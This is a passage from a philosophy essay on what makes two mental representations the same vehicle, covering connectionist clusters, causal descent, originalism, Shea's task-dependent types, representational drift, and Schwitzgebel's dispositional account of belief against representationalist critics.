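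Shea applied the criterion to connectionist networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit passes its level of activation to the units in the next layer, multiplied by the weight of the connection. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs. It is fairly clear what the output units stand for, because the designers decided that, but much less clear what the vehicles are in the "hidden" layers between input and output. Shea proposes that they are clusters in the layer's state space, though one could instead treat each unit's activation as a separate symbol.

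A state space has one dimension for each unit, so any pattern of activation across the layer is a point in it. For example, a hidden layer might have two units, with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, connected to a single unit in the next layer by weights of 2 and −2. That unit receives 2*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ and switches on if the total is above zero. The pattern (0.9, 0.1) gives it 1.6 and the nearby pattern (0.85, 0.15) gives it 1.4, so it switches on for both. The pattern (0.1, 0.9) gives it −1.6, so it stays off. Nearby patterns have similar effects here because the total is a weighted sum, so a small change in the activations changes it only slightly. If training leaves many patterns bunched around (0.9, 0.1) and many around (0.1, 0.9), the layer has two clusters and therefore, on Shea's proposal, two vehicles, each with many realizers.

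Real networks do form clusters. In the 1980s Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to convert written English into speech sounds. When they grouped the patterns in its hidden layer by distance, the vowels fell into one large group and the consonants into another, although they had trained the network only to produce the correct individual sounds. Clusters also let investigators compare networks with different weights and numbers of units, since two networks may divide the same examples into the same groups. To match the groups, however, an investigator has to look at which external inputs fall into each, because coordinates in a layer of two units can't be compared directly with coordinates in a layer of eighty. Shea himself later argued that a system's surroundings help determine which of its vehicles belong to the same type.

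Two patterns can be far apart in state space and still be alike for processing. In the two-unit example, the patterns (0.2, 0) and (1, 0.8) are far apart, but both give the later unit an input of 0.4. That input depends only on how much more active the first hidden unit is than the second, and the difference is 0.2 in both patterns. The patterns may belong to different vehicles if vehicles are regions of state space, but they belong to the same vehicle if a vehicle is any set of patterns that have the same effect on the next layer. Such cases are rarer in a realistic network, where each layer feeds many units with different weights, but closeness is still at best a guide to whether two patterns meet the criterion.

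The criterion does not require clusters. Drayson notes that the vehicles would be symbols in a classical computer. In a system described by how it changes over time, they might be attractor basins, which are sets of states from which the system settles into the same final condition.

### Counting vehicles in the face area

How many vehicles someone has depends on how we type them, which is central to a disagreement between Drayson and Rupert. In *Embodiment, Consciousness, and the Massively Representational Mind*, Rupert (2011) argues that the brain contains far more representations than introspection suggests and that a great many of them share their contents. He also claims that the number of active vehicles with a given content helps explain behaviour, including how quickly and accurately people perform a task and whether they can report what they see.

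Some of Rupert's evidence comes from experiments on touch. An experimenter presses two points against someone's arm so close together that they feel like one. The person sees the arm through a window that hides the points. People who can see their arm are better at telling that there are two points, and a magnifying lens in the window helps them further. Seeing another object in the same place does not help, so attending to the right location is not enough. Rupert concludes that a visually activated representation of the arm is working together with a tactile one. Drayson replies that the second representation may help because it is visual, not because there are two representations. If the number were what mattered, an auditory representation should help just as much.

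The example that best suits Rupert's claim involves the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Moutoussis and Zeki showed people a differently coloured image in each eye, so that the colours cancelled out and they reported seeing only a uniform coloured field. Brain scans still showed activity in the face area when the hidden images were of faces, though less than when people consciously saw a face. Rupert suggests that the area contains many clusters of neurons that each represent a given face, that fewer become active when the colours cancel, and that people are more likely to report seeing a face when more clusters are active.

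Drayson objects that nobody has shown that these clusters are distinct vehicles. They are distinct only if some process in the brain responds differently to one than to another, and Rupert gives no reason to think that any does. If every process treats them alike, then by Shea's criterion they are realizers of one vehicle. Drayson thinks the problem is general. When two vehicles are distinct, their different causal contributions will explain the behaviour, and their number will add nothing to the explanation. If only the number matters, we could swap one representation for another without changing the result, so we have no grounds for calling them distinct vehicles.

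Rupert anticipates the complaint that he is merely counting realizers, but he directs his answer at people who type representations by content alone. He points out that someone with one active realizer and someone with twenty-five are both representing a face, so a psychology that included only content would leave out the difference between them. Drayson does not type representations by content alone. She would count the twenty-five realizers as one vehicle because no known process distinguishes them.

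Rupert can keep more of his position than her argument suggests. Five £1 coins can buy things that one cannot, although the machine treats each coin the same way. They are five tokens of one type, and their number makes a difference. The clusters in the face area could likewise be tokens of one vehicle, and a later process could respond to how many of them were active. Rupert would have to give up the claim that they are vehicles of different types, but he could still say that their number explains behaviour. We also don't know whether the number of active clusters varies. The scans measured the overall level of activity, which could rise because more clusters respond or because the same clusters respond more strongly.

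Drayson allows that Rupert might count tokens, but only by doing without vehicles. The representations in his examples lie outside central thought, and she suggests that they may not give rise to Frege cases. If they don't, psychologists could sort them by content alone, which would remove one reason for wanting vehicles. But a naturalist would still need a non-semantic way to find the tokens before explaining how they came to mean anything.

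### Whether two people could share a primitive property

Suppose mental processes respond to a neural property, such as activity in particular cells. Two people could then share a vehicle only if their brains matched in the relevant respect. Aydede calls this kind of typing the Physical Account. If we used it to explain how Jones and Smith can both believe that snow is white, we would have to say that they have physically identical sentences in their heads. He admits that no one has proved this false but finds it so unlikely that he sets the account aside. The Physical Account is in one way worse than the functional account, on which Jones and Smith lacked a common symbol for bachelors because they disagreed about them. If typing depends on neural details, they could agree about everything and still have no vehicle in common.

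Someone who accepts Rupert's explanation of the crowd around Clark Kent may not mind if vehicles are private, because that explanation does not require people to share them. But private vehicles would weaken a common argument that vehicles are real. According to Mace, realists rely on investigators seeming to find the same pattern of neural activity in different systems, which suggests that the pattern is robust and not a product of one way of looking for it. If patterns never recur from one brain to another, realists can appeal only to patterns that recur within a brain.

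The property could instead be one that physically different states share. Aydede's example is the shape of the letter "A", which can be made in sand or in wax. We can describe that shape without saying what the letter does, so a property can have many realizers without being functional. Aydede calls such properties "quasi-physical". Diameter is another, since a brass disc and a steel one can be equally wide. In both cases, we can describe what the realizers share in geometrical terms.

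It is an empirical question whether brains contain anything comparable, such as a rhythm of firing that different groups of cells can produce. Fodor did not want the distinction between types and tokens to depend on finding a single physical property for each type. In 1994 he thought it plausible that tokens of one type would all satisfy some neurological description, but he added that the description might be "very disjunctive", meaning a list of alternatives. A coin machine might have one gauge for old, heavy pound coins and another for new, light ones, and add a pound to the customer's credit either way. The old and new coins share no relevant physical property, and they count as one type only because the machine gives the same credit for both. If the realizers of a vehicle are united only in this way, they are united by a functional role.

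Within a single brain, the primitive-property view at least gives us a way to choose how to compare patterns. If the cells that receive a signal respond only to how often it arrives, then two patterns with the same firing rate count as the same, even if their exact sequences of spikes differ. This answers Goodman's warning about similarity, because the receiving cells determine the respect in which patterns must be similar. But the view gives no way to compare two brains whose receiving cells respond to different things.

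### Whether the view is functional after all

A more basic objection applies even to straightforward properties like diameter. Diameter matters to the account only because a mechanism can detect it. Being detectable means being disposed to affect a mechanism in a certain way, and such a disposition is part of a functional role. So anyone who types vehicles by what mental processes can detect seems to be a functionalist already.

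One reply is that a property is different from its detectability. A coin's diameter is the categorical basis of its disposition to pass the gauge, and the coin would be just as wide if there were no machines. The mechanism determines which property is relevant, and the property then determines the type. This works when the things that a mechanism treats alike have something else in common. The two distant patterns in the network do, because in both the first unit is more active than the second by the same amount. The old and new pound coins share no such property, so a theorist who gives this reply has to say that they are of different types, although they buy the same things.

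Drayson instead accepts that vehicles are functional. She describes a vehicle as a functional role, and its realizers as the neural states that play the role. She also thinks it matters little whether the properties that distinguish vehicles are formal, functional or physical, since all of these approaches sort vehicles by causal properties. The objection therefore doesn't threaten her view. The remaining question is whether typing vehicles by what processes detect is any better than the functional accounts that led to holism.

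Its defenders can say that a symbol's effect at the point of reading, where a process first picks it out, is much narrower than its total causal role. Every pound coin has the same effect at the gauge, and the effects differ only later. Similarly, some process in Jones must pick out his symbol for bachelors when he hears the word, and must register that two of his thoughts contain the same symbol. Neither task depends on whether he thinks bachelors are neurotic. The type is defined without reference to his beliefs, so a change in one belief does not change the types of all his symbols.

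The narrower role also lets us compare Oedipus's symbol for Jocasta last year with his symbol for her this year, which the swap test could not do. We now need to hold fixed only the process that reads the symbol, not the rest of his mind. If that process would respond to both years' tokens in the same way, he has kept the same symbol, even if his beliefs about Jocasta have changed.

This is an advantage, but it doesn't help much in comparing symbols between people. If the reading process only copies and matches symbols, all symbols have reading roles of the same form, as with Piccinini's primitive computational roles. We could match Smith's symbol to Jones's only if Smith's also had the property that Jones's process detects, which again depends on how similar their brains are.

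The advantage also depends on a clear boundary between reading a symbol and using it. The gauges respond differently to the old and new pound coins, but the credit counter responds to both in the same way, so whether the coins are of one type depends on which stage we count as the reading. An ordinary computer has a fairly clear boundary, because the circuits that read its memory stay the same when the contents of the memory change. A connectionist network's boundary is less clear, because its weights both embody what it has learned and determine how each layer responds to the one before. Suppose that further training changes the weights in the two-unit example from 2 and −2 to 2 and −1. Before the training, the patterns (0.2, 0) and (1, 0.8) both gave the later unit 0.4. Afterwards, the first still gives it 0.4, but the second gives it 1.2.

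Brains also learn largely by changing the connections between cells, so learning may sometimes alter how a brain reads its own symbols. This is still a less serious problem than the one created by typing by total role. But a pattern and the process that reads it could change together over many years, with each small change in one compensating for a change in the other. Oedipus might then never lose track of Jocasta, even though the process that now reads his symbol for her would not recognise a token from the year they married.

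## Whether history or content must help to fix sameness

Oedipus still remembers his wedding to Jocasta even if his present symbol for her differs from the original in both its causal role and the properties his mind uses to read it. A natural explanation is that he has kept one representation of her throughout. Some philosophers think the vehicle's history makes it the same representation. Others appeal to its owner's surroundings or return to its content.

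### Causal descent

Rupert suggests that, despite such changes, the earlier and later structures are one vehicle if a gradual and orderly causal process connects them. A group of neurons that fire together might lose a few members and gain a few others but remain the same vehicle, just as a choir can last for a century while its singers change.

Unlike similarity, descent is transitive. Your great-grandmother is your ancestor because a chain of parents links you to her. If we count two groups of neurons as one vehicle whenever a chain of descent links them, the first and last groups in the chain can be the same vehicle even if they share no neurons. The links must be causal, so if a stroke destroyed the old group and a new one happened to form afterwards, the new group would be a different vehicle, however similar it was.

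Descent also explains why Oedipus can remember the wedding, since each version of the structure passed on to the next what he had learned by then. But it gives no way to compare representations between two people, because neither person's neurons developed out of the other's.

In 1998, Rupert combined causal ancestry with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. He suggested that a vehicle might be an attractor, a state that the system settles into from many starting points. For example, a system might have one quantity *x*, such as the difference in activity between two groups of neurons, that changes at the rate *ax* − *x*³. If *a* is 1, then *x* rises when it is 0.5, because the rate is 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.375, and falls when it is 1.5, because the rate is 1.5 − 3.375, or −1.875. Every positive starting value leads to 1 and every negative one leads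 to −1, so the system has two attractors and, on Rupert's proposal, two vehicles.

When *a* is positive, the attractors lie at √*a* and −√*a*. If learning raises *a* from 1 to 1.44, they move from 1 and −1 to 1.2 and −1.2. So we still need descent to identify attractors over time. The attractor now at 1.2 is the one that used to be at 1 because it moved there gradually.

### Concepts with a common origin

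A related view, which Sainsbury and Tye call originalism, focuses on a concept's origin rather than on each later step in its history. In *Seven Puzzles of Thought and How to Solve Them* (2012), they hold that a concept's origin, rather than its meaning or what its owner knows or believes, makes it the concept it is. They had also argued, in *An Originalist Theory of Concepts* (2011), that many features of thinking depend on the vehicles of thought rather than on the contents. Their concepts therefore have much of the explanatory role that other philosophers give to vehicles.

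Unlike descent, originalism lets people share concepts easily. If Smith picks up the word "quark" from Jones, who learned it from a physicist, all three may have a concept that goes back to the same introduction. They can share it even if they disagree about almost everything about quarks.

Originalism also allows a concept to change its reference. "Madagascar" was apparently once a name for part of the African mainland and became the island's name through a misunderstanding. The philosopher Gareth Evans used this case to argue against theories on which a name refers to whatever people first used it for. Mousavian and Zarepour (2018), in *Concept originalism, reference-shift and belief reports*, accept that originalism escapes this objection, but they argue that it then allows reference to shift in a wide range of cases and lacks the semantic means to deal with them.

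Frege cases raise a different difficulty for originalism. Suppose a woman hears about Mr Hart, a dentist, and a year later hears about Mr Hart, a tenor, without realising that he is the same man. Everyone she has spoken to uses one name with one origin. If origin alone determines sameness, she has a single concept of Mr Hart, yet she believes that the tenor can sing and that the dentist can't. To explain this, we need to posit two structures in her mind. An originalist could say that her concept has a new origin each time she acquires it, but then she no longer shares it with the people she learned it from, and accounting for such sharing was the theory's main attraction.

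### Splitting, merging and duplicates

Historical accounts face a familiar puzzle when one vehicle splits into two. Suppose Nora has mistaken identical twins at her office for one man, and has a single vehicle for him, a group of neurons. When she discovers her mistake, the group divides, and each half gains new neurons until she has a separate vehicle for each twin. Both develop from the old vehicle in a gradual and orderly way. If descent is enough for sameness, each is the same vehicle as the old one, so they must be the same as each other. But they can't be, since one leads her to say "Tom" and the other leads her to say "Will".

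Merging causes the same problem as splitting. When Mary learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, her two vehicles for him might become one. If the new vehicle is the same as both of the old ones, then she had only one vehicle all along, and we can no longer explain why she once accepted a sentence about Twain and rejected the matching one about Clemens. Attractors can both merge and split. In the equation above, the two attractors meet at 0 as *a* falls to 0, and they separate again if *a* becomes positive.

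If we add that a vehicle survives only if it does not split or merge, then whether Tom's half is the old vehicle depends on Will's half. If an injury had destroyed Will's half on the first day, Tom's half would have been the old vehicle, although nothing in it would have been different. No process that reads Tom's half could respond to whether it is the old vehicle. An originalist might say instead that Nora's discovery introduces two new concepts. This is plausible when there is a moment of discovery, but less so when a vehicle divides over several months.

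A duplicate with no past tests more directly whether history matters. Shea, discussing theories that derive content from evolution, mentions an exact physical copy of a creature that comes into existence by chance. The copy would behave just as an evolved creature does, but on those theories none of its states would represent anything. A similar case can be made for vehicles. If a chance duplicate of Oedipus appeared in Thebes, one of his mental structures would match Oedipus's vehicle for Jocasta neuron for neuron, and he would greet her as his wife. The two men have the same type of vehicle on the functional and primitive-property accounts, but not on the historical accounts, because the duplicate's structure neither descends from Oedipus's nor shares its origin.

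The conflict largely disappears if we separate being the same individual from being the same type. For example, a library's copy of *Emma* remains the same copy after repairs and rebinding because of its history, but it belongs to the same edition as another copy because the two share a text and layout. Likewise, descent can explain how Oedipus keeps one stored structure over the years, while present properties explain why he and his duplicate have structures of the same type. Oedipus's structure might even persist while changing its type, as a book would if someone gradually replaced its pages with those of a later edition. His memory of the wedding requires the structure to persist, but not to stay the same type.

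### One machine, two sets of vehicles

So far, the factors that might make vehicles the same have all been inside the head or in its history. Shea argues that a system's surroundings matter too, because the same machinery can contain different vehicles when it has a different task.

His example is a device that receives two groups of blobs on a touch screen. It cuts each blob into as many pieces as there are blobs in the other group, then joins each piece from one group to a piece from the other. Suppose the first group has two blobs with areas of 3 and 5, and the second has three with areas of 1, 2 and 4. The device cuts each group into six pieces, with total areas of 8 and 7. It then joins the pieces in pairs and displays six blobs with a total area of 15.

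The device has multiplied two by three to get six, and also added 8 and 7 to get 15. Shea imagines someone using it to work out how much ink is needed to print both groups, in which case it is an adder. Someone could also use it to teach children multiplication, in which case it is a multiplier. The vehicles differ along with the contents. In the multiplier, six blobs with a total area of 15 and six with a total area of 16 are the same vehicle, because only the number of blobs matters. In the adder they are different vehicles, but five blobs and six blobs are the same vehicle if their total areas are equal.

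On Shea's view, the number of blobs and their total area are both real properties of the display, and we can specify either without mentioning the surroundings. The task determines only which of these properties sorts the tokens into vehicles, so an observer can't divide up the device however she likes. He argues that this is enough to preserve the advantages of believing in real vehicles, because we can still explain why a system gains and loses representations one at a time, and why an error at one step affects only the steps that depend on it.

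Someone who thinks vehicles depend only on what is inside could reply that the device always responds to both number and area, so the swap test would treat any difference in either as a difference in type. But this would produce too many types for each task. For the person estimating ink, five blobs and six blobs of equal total area would count as different vehicles, even though the difference doesn't affect her result.

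Shea holds that a structure is a vehicle only if it stands in the right relations to its surroundings to have content. If he is right, it is less clear that we have set content aside. His claim goes further than Mace and Roskies's point that investigators need content to find vehicles, because it concerns what makes something a vehicle.

Still, appealing to the surroundings need not make the account circular, as naturalists feared, by identifying tokens through the meaning they are supposed to explain. On Shea's view, we can describe the surroundings through causes, correlations and what a system evolved or learned to do, none of which presupposes meaning. The same facts then help to determine both the vehicles and their contents. So a theorist can give a non-semantic account of vehicles, but she can't complete it before looking outside the head. She also has to explain how a brain gets its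 task, since the touch-screen device gets its task from people who already have purposes.

### Bees that fly home from anywhere

Knoll (2015) argues more directly for content in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*. He thinks we need content to sort the states of some mental processes into types but not the states of others, depending on how many kinds of information can affect the process.

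Highly encapsulated processes, which respond only to a narrow range of inputs, are at one extreme. In early vision, for example, we can predict what a process will do next from how light has affected the receptors in the eye. Scientists may describe the process as estimating the colour of the light that falls on a scene, but according to Knoll they could state the same generalisations without giving its states any content.

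He contrasts this with an analyst judging an object's colour from a satellite photograph. She assumes the light is white, changes her mind after reading research on daylight, and changes it again when she learns that the area has red soil and constant cloud. Almost any fact could be relevant, so we can't list in advance the sights and sounds that would make her revise her estimate. Philosophers call such reasoning isotropic.

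Knoll finds something similar in honeybees. Randolf Menzel and colleagues carried bees in the dark to arbitrary places around their hive and released them. The bees flew home, and some visited a feeder first, although all their earlier flights to the feeders had begun at the hive. They had no record of the outward journey to retrace, and they probably had not stored views from every release point. Each bee started from different sensations and needed a different route. Knoll infers that the bees shared some state between their sensations and their routes, and that its place in the causal network varied from bee to bee. He thinks we can say what they shared only by saying that the state was about the hive.

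Shoppers may crowd into a grocery on a Saturday because they all believe there is a sale, even though one saw an advertisement, another heard from a neighbour, and a third noticed the traffic. The content of a belief also lets us predict what would change someone's mind. A walker who thinks she is heading north may change her mind after seeing a compass, moss on a tree or the Pole Star, which look nothing alike but are all evidence of which way is north.

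These examples show that psychologists need content for some generalisations, but not that content makes two structures the same vehicle. The shoppers could have the same belief about the sale even if no two of them had a vehicle in common, just as Rupert's fleeing crowd could share the content *mild-mannered* without sharing vehicles. Knoll himself says that in each individual, non-semantic properties carry out the reasoning. He also leaves open the possibility that selected parts of a state's computational role determine its type, which is the "molecular" approach.

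Even if a state has countless possible causes, its occurrences may share something besides their content. Countless different events can lead someone to ring a doorbell, but we can easily describe the bell's sound without mentioning visitors. Similarly, one bee's brain may use the same kind of activity to represent the hive wherever the bee is released. If the occurrences shared no such property, Knoll's argument would be harder to resist, and the naturalist's circle would threaten beliefs in particular, since almost any evidence can lead someone to revise a belief.

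### Knowing which cells without knowing which properties

Neuroscientists would have to find out whether brains contain such properties, but Mace argues that they often lack a rule for doing so. She calls this the vehicle indeterminacy problem. Researchers can locate an ensemble, a population of neurons that seems to work as a unit, by altering an animal's genes so that active neurons produce a fluorescent protein. The glow shows which cells were active, but not whether the vehicle is the arrangement of those cells, the connections between them or their links to other parts of the brain. So when another ensemble lights up a week later, the researchers don't know what it must have in common with the first to count as the same pattern.

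In practice, researchers ignore some of the detail, which Mace calls coarse-graining. For example, they average the firing of many neurons or count how many cells in a region are active. Mace allows this if the simplified pattern captures how the mechanism performs its task, occurs in other systems that do the same task, and helps explain the performance. But a pattern could satisfy these conditions and still leave out details that matter to the brain. If 100 of 1,000 cells are active on Monday and a completely different 100 are active on Friday, a researcher who records only the percentage will find no change.

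Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* separates uncertainty about the boundaries of a memory trace's vehicle from uncertainty about what kind of thing the vehicle is. If a new method adds some neurons to an ensemble, researchers may not know whether they have described the old vehicle better or found a new one. Researchers also disagree about whether the vehicle is an ensemble, a set of connections or something molecular. An experiment that reactivates cells doesn't easily settle this disagreement, because it alters several of these candidates at once.

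Mace concludes that we should be pragmatists about vehicles and choose descriptions for their usefulness, but her evidence supports a weaker conclusion. She describes the indeterminacy as a lack of knowledge, and there could be a fact about which properties later cells detect even if we don't know it. Her evidence does undermine any claim that neuroscientists have already established that vehicles are real by repeatedly finding the same ones.

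### What the accounts predict about drift

Neuroscientists call it "representational drift" when the set of cells that respond to something gradually changes while the animal's surroundings and behaviour stay much the same. An imaginary, simplified case shows how the accounts differ. A mouse runs a familiar maze for eleven weeks while an experimenter records 1,000 of its neurons. In the first week, 100 of them fire as it approaches a left turn that leads to food. Each week after that, ten of the original cells drop out of the group and ten new ones join, so 90 of the original cells remain in the second week, 50 in the sixth and none in the eleventh. The mouse takes the turn correctly throughout.

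| What sameness depends on | Is it the same vehicle in weeks 1 and 11? |
|---|---|
| The particular cells | No, because the groups have no cells in common |
| Functional role, described in each week separately | Yes, if the same sights activate each group and each causes the same responses |
| The swap test, run in week 11 | Only if activating the original cells would have the same effects as activating the present ones |
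| Properties that later cells detect directly | Yes if the later cells respond only to how many cells fire, no if they respond to which ones |
| Causal descent | Yes, because each week's group developed from the last |
| Origin | Yes, if the mouse formed the representation when it first learned the maze and has not formed a new one |
| Shea's task-dependent types | Only if the groups share an internal property that matters for running the maze |
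| Content | Yes, if both groups represent the left turn |

The two functional tests can give different results. If the cells that control the mouse's movements have adjusted to the drift, each group has the same role in its own week, but the original group would no longer work in week 11. Causal descent gives a different result from functional role if the change is sudden. Suppose the original group fell silent overnight and the mouse relearned the turn with an unrelated group of cells. The new group could have exactly the old role, but it would not descend from the old group.

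An experimenter could test part of this by stimulating the original 100 cells in week 11. If the mouse behaved as though it were approaching the turn, that would suggest downstream cells still respond to the old pattern. If nothing happened, the downstream cells might have adjusted to the new pattern, or the original cells might have lost their connections. With either result, the mouse could still have kept one stored structure through the gradual change.

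## Superficial and deep accounts of stored belief

Even if the mouse in the maze did keep one stored structure through eleven weeks of drift, we would not know from that alone whether it believes there is food to the left. A representationalist would ask whether the structure has the right content and whether the mouse's brain can use it when choosing a path. A dispositionalist would ask what the mouse is ready to do and, if mice have feelings, whether it would be surprised to find the food gone. Schwitzgebel has defended dispositionalism about belief for more than twenty years. Two representationalists, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, published a detailed attack on his version in 2018.

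### Matching a stereotype

A stereotype, as Schwitzgebel uses the word, is a cluster of properties that people associate with something. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, although a tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. Some stereotypes consist entirely of dispositions. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person, for example, includes being quick to take offence and slow to calm down. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) holds that to believe something is just "to match to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects" a stereotype of this kind.

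If Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, he will tend to say so when asked and to go to the fridge when he wants a beer. These are behavioural dispositions. He will also tend to feel surprised if he finds no beer there, which is a phenomenal disposition, meaning a disposition to have a certain conscious experience. And he will tend to conclude that there is beer in the house, which is a cognitive disposition, meaning a disposition to enter another mental state.

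No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even a feeling of agreement is not sufficient, because people sometimes feel it towards sentences they don't understand. The more of the dispositions Joe has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that he believes there is beer in the fridge. Nobody needs to have listed the dispositions beforehand, because we can work them out from our everyday understanding of people. For example, we can work out how someone would behave if they believed that a friend's bowling ball was full of custard, even though probably nobody has considered that belief before.

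The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may be stingy with his beer and keep quiet about it, or a gunman may order him not to mention it. Neither counts against his having the belief, because he would act and react as expected if the guest or the gunman left. If Joe denies having beer without such an excuse, his denial does count against it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could state a general rule for telling excuses from real departures. Some cases remain unclear however much we know, as when Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't realise that Budweiser is a beer.

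### What lies on the surface

*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) calls an account of a property superficial if it identifies having the property with a pattern in surface phenomena, and deep if it identifies having the property with something that explains the pattern. On a superficial account of cats, anything that looks and acts enough like a cat is one, whereas on a deep account it might also need the right DNA or ancestors.

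Behaviourists also had a superficial account of belief, but they counted only outward behaviour, including speech, whereas Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), he describes someone who behaves in every way as though plaid dungarees were hideous but feels an inner delight at the sight of them. A behaviourist has to say that she believes they are hideous, but Schwitzgebel expects most of us to hesitate. A person who became paralysed would still have her beliefs, because the paralysis would excuse the missing outward behaviour.

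On Schwitzgebel's account, cognitive dispositions do not bring hidden machinery back in. He treats the names of these inner states as placeholders that a Ramsey sentence could in principle remove, as one did for the marks in the toy machine. The remaining description would mention only behaviour, experience and positions in a network that connects them. Neural states and the mind's low-level organisation are not part of the surface.

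This allows a stored representation of beer to cause Joe's walk to the fridge, as long as believing does not consist in having that representation. He often compares belief to extraversion. Extraverts may share some brain state that explains why they enjoy parties, but someone who lacked that state but sought out company in all the same ways would be just as extraverted.

Schwitzgebel also leaves open whether a belief is itself a cause. He thinks that if a vase's fragility causes it to break, then a belief causes an assertion in the same sense. He would even consider identifying a particular person's belief with the categorical basis of her dispositions. The belief would then be an inner cause, but the inner state would count as that belief only because of the dispositions it supports.

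Two imaginary cases show where Schwitzgebel disagrees with deep accounts. In the first, a 22nd-century brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's head, in the mind's own language, that means giraffes are born six feet tall. But Andi would guess three feet if asked, and would be astonished if a zookeeper told her that six feet is correct. Schwitzgebel says that she doesn't believe giraffes are born six feet tall, whatever the scanner finds. In the second, aliens arrive who happily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleasure when they succeed, and admire others who make the same trade. We would say that they value molybdenum more than gold before learning anything about what is inside them.

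A representationalist can reply that Andi's case is impossible, because a sentence that did so little would not be stored as a belief. Schwitzgebel answers that he would then take the greatest mismatch between structure and dispositions that the representationalist allows, and ask whether we would want to apply the word "belief" according to the structure or the dispositions. It is harder to say whether Andi has stored a sentence at all if nothing would ever lead her to use it, even inwardly.

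### A billion beliefs about beer

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, names three problems for representationalism: causal specification, tacit belief and indiscrete belief. His target is a strong version of the view, which he describes in the extract *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). On this version, people normally believe something only if they have a representation with exactly that content. The representation is either present or absent, never partly present. Particular representations, rather than others with similar contents, cause actions and inferences.

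The problem of causal specification arises whenever someone acts. When Cynthia gets up from the sofa to fetch a beer, she may be acting on a representation that there is beer in the fridge, or that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, or that there are at least three bottles in the usual place. If the strong form is right, exactly one list of representations caused her action. It would follow, absurdly in Schwitzgebel's view, that if a friend said Cynthia went because she thought there was beer, someone with a good enough scanner could correct the friend on the grounds that she had really used the representation about Lucky Lager.

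A representationalist need not make this absurd correction. If a piece of flint breaks a window, it is also true that a stone broke it. Likewise, the friend's explanation could be true because of a more specific representation of Lucky Lager. This reply still commits the representationalist to there being a definite fact about what Cynthia retrieved. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wrote before Schwitzgebel developed the problem in this form, so they did not answer it directly, but they regard what a person has stored as a question for experiments to settle.

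The problem of tacit belief concerns how much someone would have to store if every belief were explicitly represented. Cynthia believes that her fridge contains fewer than 100 bottles, and presumably also fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on without end. Even if we ignore such endless series, the number of beliefs is large. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* gives an example with nine variables, such as the beer's location, brand, price, number and container, each with ten independent values. That makes 10⁹, or one billion, combinations. If Cynthia explicitly represented only 1 per cent of them, she would have 10 million stored representations about a few bottles of beer.

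For Cynthia to believe all billion, the ten values of each variable have to be descriptions that she accepts together, such as "in the fridge door", "in the kitchen" and "in the usual place". If the values were ten different shelves, she would have at most one belief about where the beer is. The exact total hardly matters, since six variables would still give a million combinations, and 1 per cent of those is 10,000.

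One possible solution is that a person stores the individual descriptions rather than every combination of them. Nine lists of ten contain only 90 descriptions, and someone who had stored those could put together any of the billion combinations when she needed it. Representationalists have long drawn a similar distinction between core beliefs, which a person has explicitly stored, and tacit beliefs, which she could quickly derive from the core ones.

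Schwitzgebel objects that this gives up the claim that believers normally have a representation with exactly the content they believe. It also counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112, whose digits add up to 4, is not. But before doing the sum, most people who know the rule were only disposed to form this belief and did not yet have it. And if a person's core beliefs contain a hidden contradiction, she can derive any claim from them in standard logic.

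Schwitzgebel prefers a gradual boundary between believing and not believing. The dispositional stereotype for believing that there are eight planets overlaps heavily with the one for believing that there is one fewer than nine. Someone with either belief would look for the missing planet on a chart that showed seven. As the descriptions get odder, the person's dispositions fit them less well, and no one has to decide which belief she has stored.

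Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could distinguish stored beliefs from derived ones, because making an inference usually takes longer than retrieving a representation. Someone who has stored only that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127. They add that only relative times are informative, since people may need longer to recall an old password than to work out that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush.

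*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* presents Schwitzgebel's doubts about such tests. One sentence may take longer to judge than another simply because it is harder to read. Experimenters could avoid part of this difficulty by teaching two groups different facts and then asking them the same question. Suppose one group learns that a fridge contains Lucky Lager and the other learns that it contains beer. Both then judge the sentence "There is beer in the fridge", which is equally easy for both to read. If the Lucky Lager group responded more slowly, its members probably needed an extra step. But the result would concern a fact they had just learned, and would be a long way from showing that Cynthia's billion beliefs divide neatly into two kinds.

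### Fading names and closed bridges

Some people seem neither to believe something nor to lack the belief, and this is the problem of indiscrete belief. At university, you could name your friend Konstantin at once. Twenty years later you can pick his name from a list, and twenty years after that you need heavy prompting. Juliet, a white professor, sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful, but white faces attract her more readily. Ben reads an email about a closed bridge, tells his wife about it and drives towards the bridge the next morning. Schwitzgebel thinks the right answer to whether such people have the belief is "kind of", and that there is nothing further to find out once we have described all their dispositions.

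Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that failing to access a representation is different from failing to store it. You may have stored Konstantin's name all along and just found it harder to retrieve. Access also comes in degrees. A representation may be available to many mental systems or only one, and may come to mind easily or only under rare conditions. So a representation can be fully stored even though its influence is uneven.

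To explain Juliet and Ben, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict one another. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could go on believing all three because he did not use them together. On this account, Juliet has stored both an egalitarian belief and a racist one. She draws on the egalitarian belief when she speaks and plans, while the racist one affects her quicker reactions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore reject the popular image of a single "belief box" in the head. They think philosophers introduced it only to express the idea that believing, hoping and doubting the same thing are different relations to one representation.

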